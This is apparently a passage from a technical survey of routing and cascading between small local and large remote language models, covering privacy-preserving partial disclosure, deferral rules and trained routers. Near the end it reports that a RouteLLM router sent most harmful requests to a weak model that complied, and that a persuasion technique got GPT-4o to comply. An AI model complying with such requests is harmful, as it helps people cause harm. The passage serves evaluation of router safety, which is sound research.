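Even a prompt with no personal details can reveal what the user is trying to do. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals. With every name and number removed, the request still suggests a shortage and perhaps an outbreak. Across 100 tasks, a remote model could work out the user's purpose 93% to 99% of the time without the sensitive values. The paper's solution is to disguise the task as a different one with the same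 mathematics, such as sharing computer chips among jobs, and to translate the answer back on the device. This cut the rate to almost zero, but it would not help with the question about warfarin, where the answer depends on facts about the drugs themselves.

### Partial disclosure compared with the alternatives

Partial disclosure could still work despite these failures, because many private details are irrelevant to the question. The remote model can warn the woman about ibuprofen without her name or address. In *Masking Is Not Enough* (2026), removing identifiers from medical questions barely changed how useful the answers were, while heavier rewriting reduced their usefulness more. A system that hides only the irrelevant details could therefore be more accurate than a local model alone and more private than a system that sends everything.

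The table shows how far the tests support this. The first row gives the quality score described above, and the other rows give the share of correct answers.

| Method and task | Everything local | Partial disclosure | Everything sent | Leakage under partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON, messages to ChatGPT | 81.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 7.5% of private details |
| Minions, health records | 46.8% | 74.0% | 74.8% | Not measured |
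| PAPILLON, medical exam questions | 60.7% | 49.2% | 79.5% | A detail in 46.7% of requests |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter, same questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 79.5% | A detail in 4.2% of requests |
| PAPILLON, emergency visits | 48.5% | 52.6% | 62.3% | A detail in 21.2% of visits |
| PrivMeSA, same visits | 56.2% (after training) | 59.2% | 62.3% | A detail in 0.9% of visits |

Partial disclosure was more accurate than the local model alone in five of the six rows, but never as accurate as sending everything. The argument for it is that it exposes less for a modest loss of accuracy, but the loss was larger than that on the exam questions. Minions comes closest to matching the accuracy of full disclosure, but its privacy benefit is unknown because there is no leakage figure for it.

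The last two rows also show how much accuracy depends on the local model. In PrivMeSA, their own system, Wang and colleagues trained the local model to decide what to ask the remote model and what to withhold. Training the same local model to work alone raised its accuracy from 48.5% to 56.2%, better than PAPILLON did with remote help. Consulting the remote model then added only 3 points on average. It helped most with diagnosis, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 38.0%. The model that worked alone was slightly better at predicting whether the patient would go home or stay in hospital. A hospital might therefore do best to consult the remote model only about diagnoses.

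Hui and colleagues report a much larger gain on medical conversations, from 55.0% for Llama-3.1-8B alone to 89.5% with their router. The 55.0% figure may be unreliable, because the 71.8% they list for Llama alone on the messages to ChatGPT is exactly what Li, Raghuram and colleagues reported for PAPILLON before tuning. The 2024 figure for Llama alone was 81.5%. The scores for three other local models also match the untuned PAPILLON results, so the comparison probably makes local models look worse than they are.

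A weak local model tends to reduce both accuracy and privacy. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, tuned PAPILLON scored 58.0% on the messages to ChatGPT and leaked 39.3% of the private details. If a product worked this way, people with older phones could get worse answers and give away more about themselves. Other people's privacy is at risk too. Li, Raghuram and colleagues noticed that the local model Mistral-Small protected details less well in text that was not about the user, such as a passage to translate.

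Training can close much of this gap. With Granite 4.2 8B, PAPILLON revealed a personal detail in 79.9% of the emergency visits, while PrivMeSA did so in 0.2%. PrivMeSA was also almost as accurate with Granite as with the larger Gemma model. But the protection may not carry over to situations left out of the training. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma with remote models that never asked for personal information and then tested it with ones that did, it revealed a personal detail in 80.8% of visits. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the answers would not have noticed the leaks.

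## When a small model's low confidence is a good reason to escalate

PAPILLON and Minions use the remote model on every request, while a cascade uses it only on the requests its deferral rule selects. The usual rule is to escalate when the small model's confidence is low. This idea is decades older than language models, and it works well only under certain conditions. Researchers worked out those conditions first for image classifiers and then for models that write text.

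### Chow's rule and the optimal rule

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories and usually gives a probability for each category. Under Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, the classifier declines whenever the highest of these probabilities falls below a threshold. In a cascade, declining means escalating the input to the large model. If the threshold is 0.80, a small spam filter escalates a message that it gives a 0.60 probability of being spam.

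Chow's rule takes no account of how good the large model is. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the rule that would be best if the operator knew how likely each model was to be right. Let p_S be the small model's chance of being right on a particular request, p_L the large model's chance, and c the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors. If c = 0.1, the operator is willing to pay for ten calls to avoid one error. The two choices then have these expected costs:

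keep the small model's answer: 1 − p_S

escalate: (1 − p_L) + c

The cost of running the small model doesn't appear, because a cascade pays it either way. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

p_L − p_S > c

Suppose the cost of escalating, c, is 0.1, and the small model reports a confidence of 0.60 on two requests and does have a 0.60 chance of being right on each. On the first, the large model has a 0.62 chance of being right, so escalating gains 0.02 and costs 0.1. On the second, the large model's chance is 0.95, so escalating gains 0.35 for the same cost. Only the second request is worth escalating, but a rule based only on the small model's confidence must escalate both or neither.

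Chow's rule is the special case in which the large model is always right. With p_L = 1, the condition becomes p_S < 1 − c, a threshold of 0.9 in this example. Confidence can also work when the large model makes mistakes. If the large model has the same chance of being right on every request, the requests with the lowest confidence also gain the most from escalation. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that p_S only needs to put requests in the same order as the gap between the two models does. That is often roughly true, which helps explain why such a simple rule has been hard to beat.

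The formula treats all errors as equally bad, whether the model gets a drug dose or a film title wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that it is easy to extend to errors that differ in harm. If an error does w times the usual harm, the condition becomes w(p_L − p_S) > c. With w = 10, the first request above is worth escalating, because its gain of 0.02 now counts as 0.2. Operators who send every medical question to a stronger model are in effect assuming a large w. But if the large model is no more likely to answer a request correctly, escalating it isn't justified at any value of w.

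### Where confidence fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three conditions under which a small model's low confidence is not a reliable sign that escalating will help. They tested each condition on images, using pairs of existing classifiers.

A small model's low confidence can be a poor reason to escalate when the large model is a specialist. In one experiment, the small model was trained on all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet picture collection, while the larger one was trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, routing by the small model's confidence alone worked about as well as a rule that also used the larger model's confidence. At 4% and 2% it did worse than that rule, because it sent non-dog pictures the small model was unsure about to a model trained mainly on dogs. Something similar could happen in a product whose remote model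 is strong at programming but weak in the user's language.

The labels may be noisy, meaning the recorded answers are partly random. The researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Neither model could do better than chance on those categories, so the small model's confidence was low and the large model could not help. The confidence rule still used much of its escalation allowance on them.

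Finally, a small model's confidence may be a poor guide to what to escalate when requests differ from its training data. The researchers trained both models on data in which some categories had 500 pictures each and the rest only 50, then tested them on an even mix. The larger model did better than the small one on the rare categories, so pictures from those categories were the ones to escalate. But the small model's confidence still reflected the training mix and did not identify them well.

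### Rules fitted to two models

One fix is to train a small network to predict when the large model will do better than the small one. The operator runs both models on a sample of requests with known answers and labels each request +1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small one was right, and 0 otherwise. The network learns to predict this label from the small model's probabilities, and the cascade escalates when the prediction exceeds c. Once the network is trained, the cascade can decide whether to escalate without running the large model.

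This can work because the full set of probabilities holds more information than the highest one alone. If the small model divides its probability among six breeds of dog, the picture probably shows a dog, and the specialist will probably recognise it. If it divides its probability among a ladle, a wrench and a flute, the specialist is unlikely to help, even though the top probability could be the same.

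Jitkrittum and colleagues found that such fitted rules did as well as confidence when both models were generalists and better under each of the three conditions. But Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, saw little improvement over plain confidence in the same experiments. When the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, its errors became harder to predict, and one of the fitted rules did well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. If nothing available to the small model predicts the large model's errors, a fitted rule can do no better than confidence.

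Warren and Dras tried to get better information about the large model without calling it. They paired two Llama-2 language models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and trained a third model of 86 million parameters to estimate from the question alone how likely the larger Llama was to answer correctly. A simple classifier combined this estimate with measurements of the depth at which each possible answer became likely inside the smaller Llama, and learned to recognise errors that the larger one could correct.

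They then compared this system with a cascade that escalated 20% of requests based on the small model's top probability. On hard science questions, their system matched the cascade's accuracy while escalating only 8.6%. On commonsense questions, where both models were weak, it had to escalate 17.8%. Across five sets of questions and two starting rates, it saved an estimated 5.8% to 42.5% of total computation.

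The largest saving came on yes-or-no questions, where the readings from inside the small model did slightly better without the estimate of the large model's confidence. Even the large model's real confidence did not help there, so this saving is little evidence that knowing it is valuable. The estimate did help on the hard science questions and on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The large model's confidence, the theory's missing ingredient, is therefore useful on some tasks, but on others there is more to gain from better readings of the small model.

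### Requests that neither model can settle

Ambiguous requests are common, whereas noisy labels in an image collection are an artificial problem. Suppose someone tells an assistant to text Mark and has two contacts called Mark, each equally likely to be the one they mean. The small model's confidence is rightly 0.50, and a larger model with the same information would also have to guess.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, a paper from Apple and two universities, divide the small model's expected loss into two parts. The irreducible part would remain even with a perfect model, and the reducible part is what escalation could remove. They also allow the system to abstain, which can mean asking the user to clarify. With a charge α for escalating and a penalty β for abstaining, the costs are

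keep: irreducible + reducible

escalate: irreducible + α

abstain: β

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the expected loss from texting Mark is at least 0.5 with either model, so the system should ask which Mark the user means. If the small model is equally unsure about another request but a perfect model would be certain, the expected loss from escalating is only 0.1. A rule based on total uncertainty would treat the two requests alike.

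Peale and colleagues' method for telling these cases apart needs several independent annotations per example. Suppose a small model gives "yes" a 50% chance on each of a group of yes-or-no questions. Either each question is truly ambiguous, or half have a clear yes and half a clear no that the model cannot distinguish. The two possibilities look identical with one recorded answer per question, but two independent answers would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second. The method applies to classification rather than free text.

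An operator can change α or β without retraining anything. The method assumes that the large model is better everywhere, so it doesn't handle specialist models that outperform the large one on some tasks. It brought no significant gain in some experiments. If the ambiguous requests are also the ones the small model handles worst, separating the two kinds of uncertainty adds little.

### Confidence in generated text

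A classifier gives one set of probabilities per input, but a language model gives one for every token it writes. An answer of 50 tokens comes with 50 probabilities, which a deferral rule has to turn into a single score. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, began with the two most direct versions of Chow's rule:

sum = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n

average = sum / n

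Here p_1 is the probability of the first token, and so on up to the last. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures how likely the model was to produce the whole answer.

Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens penalises length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.59, and fifty give 0.005, so a threshold on the sum would escalate the longer answer even though the model was equally sure of every token. Length deserves some weight, since the longest outputs in a French-to-English translation test often repeated a phrase over and over, and a larger model might well have avoided that. But the sum gives it too much. The average has the opposite bias and escalates too many short answers, because the model tends to become more certain as it writes and a long answer contains more of these later tokens.

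Both scores can also hide one doubtful word. In a 20-token sentence about a medicine, 19 tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the dose 0.30. In a second sentence, all 20 tokens might have a probability of 0.90. The first sentence has the higher product, 0.25 against 0.12, and the higher average, equivalent to 0.93 per token against 0.90. Both rules would therefore escalate the second sentence first. A rule based on the least certain token would first escalate the sentence with the doubtful dose.

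Gupta and colleagues generalise this idea with quantiles. If an answer's token probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest, the 0 quantile is the lowest and the 0.8 quantile is the value four-fifths of the way up. They also trained a small network to combine several quantiles with the sum and the average. They tested these scores on cascades from one FLAN-T5 language model to a larger one, both with under a billion parameters. The table shows how using each score changed answer quality compared with random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates.

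| Task | Sum | Average | Least certain token | 0.8 quantile | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| German-to-French translation | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.3% | +2.8% | +3.6% |
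| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |

No fixed score worked on every task. On the trivia questions, escalating by the sum was worse than choosing at random, and escalating by the least certain token, which catches the doubtful dose, did just as badly.

The trained network was the best or joint best of these methods on 10 of 17 datasets. Gupta and colleagues describe the difference as minimal where another method won, but the plain sum gained almost twice as much as the network on the Swahili questions and over three times as much on a similar set in Indonesian.

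These relative percentages also make small effects look large. The 15.5% gain on trivia questions is a rise in accuracy from about 8.4% to 9.7%.

Adding information from an early layer of the large model raised the trivia gain to 19.6%. This is an option when both models run in the same data centre. A phone would have to send the user's text to the server before the router could decide whether to escalate the request, so routing could not be used to keep that text private.

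### Learning to defer

The rules so far leave the small model unchanged. Another approach is to train it for use in a cascade. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to pass an input to an expert. The expert can be a person or a larger model.

The ideal loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) counts the classifier's errors on the inputs it keeps and the expert's errors on the inputs it passes on. That count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss that treats "defer" as one more category. If q is the probability that the model gives to each option and y is the right category, the loss on one training example is

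−log q(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

The first term is the ordinary training loss for a classifier and pushes up the probability of the right category. The second pushes up the probability of deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. Suppose that, on some kind of input, the most likely category is right 60% of the time and the expert is right 95% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives that category and "defer" probabilities in the ratio 60 to 95, so "defer" has the highest probability and the input goes to the expert. Minimising the loss thus leads to the rule p_L > p_S, which is Jitkrittum and colleagues' optimal rule with the cost of the call set to zero. Without that cost, the request that the large model has a 0.62 chance of getting right would also go to the expert.

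This approach makes the classifier and rejector depend on the expert. The classifier no longer has to do well on inputs it will pass on, so it may answer them badly when the expert is unavailable. Training also requires the expert's answers to the examples, and if an operator replaces the large model, the rejector will have learned the old model's strengths rather than the new one's.

The theory also has a gap, because the guarantee that the smooth loss leads to the best rule assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent that rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, with this loss and several losses derived from it, training is not guaranteed to find an error-free model even if one of the chosen type exists. This matters for small models, whose flexibility is limited by design.

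More recent work uses learning to defer with existing language models. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Heng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions whose answer is a passage in a given text, and reports a better balance of accuracy and cost than earlier routing methods, including for use on devices. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Mao, 2026) warns that when one expert is the best choice for most of the training examples, the learned rule can favour that expert too much. In a cascade, this could mean neglecting the minority of requests on which the other model is better.

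### Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper, a method from Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, keeps Chow's rule and changes the small model so that its confidence is more useful. It takes a model that has already learned its task and trains it further with a loss that depends on whether its current answer is right:

right answer: α × (−log of the probability given to the right answer)

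wrong answer: (1 − α) × (distance of the probabilities from uniform)

The first line makes the model more certain when it is right. The second pushes it towards giving every option the same probability when it is wrong, such as 25% each on a four-choice question. For generated text, the loss applies to each token separately. The operator chooses α between 0 and 1, and a low value puts most of the weight on making wrong answers uncertain.

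Rabanser and colleagues scored each cascade by how far it moved from random escalation (0) toward ideal escalation (1). They tested Gatekeeper on image classifiers, on models that answer questions about pictures, and on a pair of Gemma language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. With the Gemma pair, Gatekeeper improved the score about sevenfold on easier science questions and tenfold on harder ones. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the untuned model had captured at most a tenth of the possible gain on the harder questions. Instructing the model to be less confident or to answer "N" when unsure did not reliably help.

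The values of α that most improved escalation also made the small model less accurate across the full range of questions. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as unlearning hard requests to concentrate on easier ones. This may be a good trade when the large model is available to handle the hard requests. But users can't reach the large model when their phone has no signal, or when their daily allowance has run out and the product falls back on the small model. They would then get worse answers than before the tuning, though the small model's low confidence could at least trigger a warning.

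Gatekeeper also does not address the other half of the optimal rule. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model gets wrong every question the large model gets wrong, so escalation never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They also consider it ideal to escalate every question the small model gets wrong, even if the large model gets it wrong too. A small model tuned this way would be as uncertain about a question that both models get wrong as about one that the large model could answer.

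### Calibration and ranking

Gatekeeper describes its method as a way to calibrate the small model, but the measured improvement was in ranking, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As the first section showed, a confidence score can be well calibrated and rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Reporting 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 90% of them are right, but it gives no way to rank them. Halving every value of a calibrated score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

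Warren and Dras found cases close to both extremes. The small Llama model's top probability tended to stay near its average accuracy, which made it look reasonable as an estimate but gave the cascade little basis for deciding which questions to escalate. Scores read from inside the model varied more, and most answers with high scores were right. By contrast, their estimate of the large model's confidence was poorly calibrated. On MMLU it still predicted which questions the large model would get right with an AUC of 0.724, before that model had produced a word, and it improved the cascade.

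Ranking requests correctly is enough for a cascade that escalates a fixed share of them by one score, but not for a rule that compares two models. Suppose the small and large models have chances of 0.80 and 0.95 of answering one request correctly, and 0.20 and 0.40 for another. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.20, so the second request should be escalated first. If the small model reports half its true confidence, the apparent gaps become 0.55 and 0.30, and the rule wrongly puts the first request ahead. The small model still ranks its own answers perfectly, but its scores are no longer on the same scale as the large model's. Warren and Dras expected this problem, so they trained a classifier to combine the two estimates instead of subtracting one from the other.

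Calibration also matters when the threshold represents a particular level of risk. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) applies a cascade to guard models, in which a light model checks every input and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. If such a system is meant to accept any input with less than a 1% chance of being harmful, its scores must be accurate probabilities, because ranking inputs correctly by risk does not show which ones fall below 1%.

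### Tests on models small enough for a device

The experiments on images and FLAN-T5 tested models that differ from those on current phones. Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, tested eight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini as the large models. They compared eight ways of measuring confidence on 14 sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense, reading and general knowledge.

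Asking the model to state its confidence worked poorly, whether in the same response or in a follow-up question. Chen and colleagues found the same, as described in the first section. Earlier research cited by Chuang and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than a model's own probabilities, so this may be another case where better calibration doesn't bring better ranking. Chuang and colleagues also excluded requests on which the model failed to give a number, and a product would have to decide what to do with those. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still used stated confidence in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, where they built a cascade in which the small model gives an answer together with its confidence in words or numbers.

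A third method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence score. This ranked Phi-3.5-mini's answers well on one set of arithmetic problems but failed on commonsense questions, so testing it only on arithmetic would have misled an operator.

Perplexity and two kinds of probe did consistently well. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the tokens. Gupta and colleagues had found this average unreliable for translation, but most of the questions here were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so answer length was less likely to distort it. The probes are small networks that use the model's internal state to predict whether its answer is right. One was trained on examples of the same kind as the test questions, and the other only on the remaining 13 datasets. The second is a more realistic test for a phone, because the phone's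 maker cannot collect labelled examples of everything users will ask.

When confidence was measured well, high confidence was a sound reason to keep a request on the device. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, one 4-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where the small model's confidence was highest. This similar accuracy supports keeping those requests local even if both models sometimes fail on them.

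*Selective Deferred Routing* (ICML 2026) builds on these internal signals. The local model always answers first. A small decision module then reads the model's internal representation of the request and either accepts the answer or picks the most suitable of several remote models. The module is trained to balance overall cost and quality, not just to predict whether the local answer is correct, so it follows the logic of the optimal rule more closely than a probe does. The paper reports better answers at lower cost than earlier methods across several model families. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) instead applies confidence to each step of a chain of reasoning, so that only the doubtful steps go to the larger model. It avoids a trained router because, according to the paper, such routers often fail when the subject changes.

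Chuang and colleagues also looked at how to set a threshold for kinds of questions the operator has never seen. They sorted the questions from 13 datasets into 30 bands of confidence, drew 10% from each band, and used this sample to choose thresholds for a fourteenth dataset. The results closely matched those from thresholds chosen using that dataset itself, because the distribution of confidence scores depended mostly on the model and the scoring method, and hardly at all on the questions.

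This makes costs easier to control, because a threshold meant to escalate 20% of requests will escalate about 20% of a new kind too. But if the scores look much the same on easy and hard datasets, the share escalated won't rise when the questions get harder. Suppose the small model is wrong on 10% of familiar requests. A perfect ranking could send all of those errors to the large model within the 20%. If the small model is wrong on 30% of a new kind, at least a third of its errors will stay on the device, however good the ranking is.

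## Routers trained on examples: RouteLLM and SafeRoute

The rules in the previous section route requests based on signs of the small model's uncertainty. A router can also learn from past requests labeled with how the models did. The choice of label determines what the router learns to predict. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) used people's votes on which of two answers they preferred. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used cases where a small guard model misjudged a text and a larger one got it right.

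### How RouteLLM predicts a win

RouteLLM chooses between a strong and a weak model. These were originally GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, both run remotely, with Mixtral costing about a hundredth as much per token. The router was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks a winner or declares a tie. After filtering, Ong and colleagues had 65,000 comparisons among 64 models. An average pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of them, too few to learn from, so the team sorted the models into tiers by overall ranking. They treated all models in the top two tiers as strong and all those in the third as weak. They kept the requests and the winners but discarded the answers.

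From these votes the router learns to estimate the chance that the strong model's answer would win. The most successful version on open-ended questions gives each model a score s for each request and turns the difference into a probability:

P(strong wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_strong − s_weak))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 for the strong model gives 0.73. The request goes to the strong model if this probability is at least α, a threshold the operator chooses. A request with a probability of 0.73 would go to GPT-4 if α were 0.7 and to Mixtral if α were 0.8. Raising α lowers the bill because fewer requests go to GPT-4.

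The published savings are now mainly of historical interest, since both models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, are long out of date. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model, a random router had to send 49% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the gap between the two models' scores. The trained router had to send 25%, and only 13.4% after the team added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 to its training data. The largest saving in the paper, a factor of 3.66, is relative to the random router (49 divided by 13.4). RouteLLM describes the quality at that point as 95% of GPT-4's, but Mixtral alone reaches about 89%, since GPT-4 scored 9.3 and the router 8.8, which puts Mixtral at about 8.3.

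The savings were smaller on other tests, 1.41 times on MMLU's exam questions and 1.49 times on school mathematics problems, and even these depended on extra training data. Routers trained only on votes did about as well as random choice on the exam questions and slightly worse on the mathematics. Ong and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because both sets resembled the Arena requests less than MT Bench did. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers, under 2% of the training data, cut the best router's share of GPT-4 calls from 45% to 35%.

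The routers handled a change of models better. Without retraining, the best of them needed about half as many strong-model calls as random routing to recover 80% of the performance gap between two Claude 3 models, and fewer than half as many for two Llama 3.1 models. The routers had evidently learned something about requests that applies to many pairs of models.

### Topic and difficulty

The routers seem to have learned largely to respond to a request's topic. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) built a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple, and categorized") to test whether routers respond to difficulty. It has 3,087 requests, many of them deliberately easy. They include 50 single-operation arithmetic problems, 1,000 short word problems, 540 problems from the easiest level of the programming site LeetCode, and about 150 translations. There are also real chat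 messages covering 17 kinds of task, 200 messages containing personal information, and 50 harmful requests.

Kassem and colleagues call a request "simple" if the weak model answers it as well as the strong one, so a router that recognised difficulty would send these requests to the weak model. They tested three RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model, and two commercial routers from Amazon. One Amazon router chooses between two Llama 3 models and the other between two Claude models. The table shows the share of requests that each router sent to the strong model.

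| Router | One-step sums | Easy LeetCode problems | Translation | Writing (MT Bench) | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 98% | 100% | 93.8% | 45% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 70% | 24% | 65.3% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 64% | 7% | 79.5% | 70% | 10% |

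The first row shows the version whose formula appears above. It sent every one-step sum to GPT-4o but only a fifth of the writing tasks. Amazon's two routers were less extreme, but they also escalated one-step sums far more often than programming problems, a pattern that difficulty does not easily explain.

Unfamiliar material doesn't explain the pattern either, because the easy questions resembled RouteLLM's training data more closely than MT Bench did. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Kassem and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of MT Bench mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero, and more questions in other categories went to the weak model too.

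The evidence has some gaps. Each MT Bench category has only 20 questions. The paper gives no scores for the weak models on the LeetCode problems, and some of those problems may have needed GPT-4o. The one-step sums are stronger evidence, because even a small model should rarely get them wrong.

*VDAR-Router* (2026) offers a likely reason for the pattern. It examines a router that looks up similar past requests and picks the model that worked for them. Given a mathematics problem, the router found past problems that used the same notation but did not necessarily need the same reasoning. Rewording a request without changing the task can also change which model receives it.

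Current commercial routers behave similarly. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 requests. They measured how closely the chosen model's ability followed the request's difficulty, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). No setting scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all requests from a given benchmark, easy or hard, to a single model.

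Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy for a given cost, encourages this. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the function that turned scores into probabilities above. The gain from escalating is then

σ(ability of large − difficulty) − σ(ability of small − difficulty)

If the large model has an ability of 2 and the small model 0, the gain from escalating is 0.46 at difficulty 1 but only 0.04 at difficulty 5, where both models usually fail. This gain is the p_L − p_S of the previous section, so a router may make the best use of its budget by leaving the hardest requests with the small model. But escalating a one-step sum is wasteful by either standard.

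The scoring also favours requests with short answers, because they cost less to escalate. In one comparison, escalating the 20% of requests with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as escalating the hardest 20%, and came within 1.6 points of the same accuracy.

### Harmful and private requests

The last column of the table matters most for safety. The matrix-factorization router sent 48 of the 50 harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B in this test, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o refused all of them when they were plainly worded. If those rates held for the routed requests, the combined system would comply with about 48 of the 50, while GPT-4o alone would comply with none.

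Mistral-7B had unusually weak safeguards, so the effect would be smaller with a safer small model. When the requests used a known persuasion technique, GPT-4o, the strong model, complied with 60% of them, so escalating them all would still have produced many harmful answers.

Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 requests sent to Mistral closely resembled examples in the training data, and they suspect that the router learned this choice from the data. Voters could have taught it this unintentionally. If a strong model refuses a harmful request and a weak one answers it, a voter who wanted an answer will probably choose the weak one. The study did not test this explanation, but a vote for the preferred answer does not separately record whether the request was harmful.

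Of the 200 messages containing personal information, which came from the collection built for PAPILLON, slightly more than half went to the strong model. Kassem and colleagues saw no cause for concern about privacy in this result. In a product with a local model, though, a similar split would be a concern because it would send about 100 of those messages off the device. RouteLLM's labels do not train it to keep such messages on the device.

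### Comparisons with simple baselines

Routing by topic can still save money, but it doesn't require an elaborate router. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods, including RouteLLM, under the same conditions. To measure the trade-off between accuracy and cost, they used 13 large models and compared each router with GPT-5, the model that did best on average. They identified that model in hindsight. A later section discusses how to choose such a baseline.

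At best, routing improved on GPT-5's accuracy by 4% in relative terms, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. Avengers-Pro, which had the best trade-off at almost every price, trains no neural network. It sorts past requests into 64 groups by similarity and looks up which models did well on each group. Several more elaborate routers failed to beat GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, even though GPT-5 was among the models it could choose.

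In a separate test on 20 small models of similar size, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that sends every request in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. When at most three of the 20 models answered a request correctly, two leading routers picked one of the correct models less than a quarter of the time. This test is better evidence about choosing among similar models than about escalating to a stronger one.

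Wang and colleagues compared routers with a random choice between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same total cost. All 14 commercial router settings scored lower than random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 points, although the smallest difference was within the margin of error. The team then built a two-model router that followed difficulty more closely, but it also did no better than random choice. They conclude that a router adds little once an operator has picked two good models.

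Another weakness of RouteLLM is that it reads only the latest message in a conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" On its own, the question looks like a request for a recipe. In the paper's tests on real chats with five Qwen models, RouteLLM used a budget somewhat better than random choice did. But matching the strongest model's quality cost about as much with RouteLLM as with random choice (0.98 against 0.97 on a normalised scale). A router that tracked the conversation and which models had already processed it reduced this cost to 0.59.

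### How SafeRoute learns from failures

A chat service may run a guard model on every prompt and every answer, so a small guard saves a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues paired the 1-billion-parameter Llama-Guard-3-1B with its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. In one of their examples, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game Hitman, and a chatbot answers with advice about the game. The small guard calls the exchange harmful and the large one correctly calls it safe. SafeRoute's training label for this exchange is 1, by the rule

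label = 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right

label = 0 otherwise

SafeRoute's label marks exactly the errors that escalation would correct, so examples that both guards get wrong are labeled 0. RouteLLM's votes are less precise, because the strong model can win even when the weak model's answer was good enough. But SafeRoute also assigns 0 when only the small guard is right, where escalation would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested fitted rules that gave those cases a separate label, −1.

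The small guard always runs first, so SafeRoute is in effect a cascade with a trained deferral rule. The router is a small network that takes as input the guard's internal state at the last token of the text. The guard's own verdict is computed from the same state. This design adds little computation and gives the router information about how the guard responded to the text.

Correctable errors are rare, making up 86 (5.09%) of the 1,689 exchanges in the WildGuardMix test set. A router that never escalated would pick the right guard for about 95% of the exchanges but correct none of these errors. To deal with this, Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example, labelled the paraphrases by the same rule, and gave each training batch roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros. Adding paraphrases improved the routing up to a point, then stopped helping,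 probably because they were too alike.

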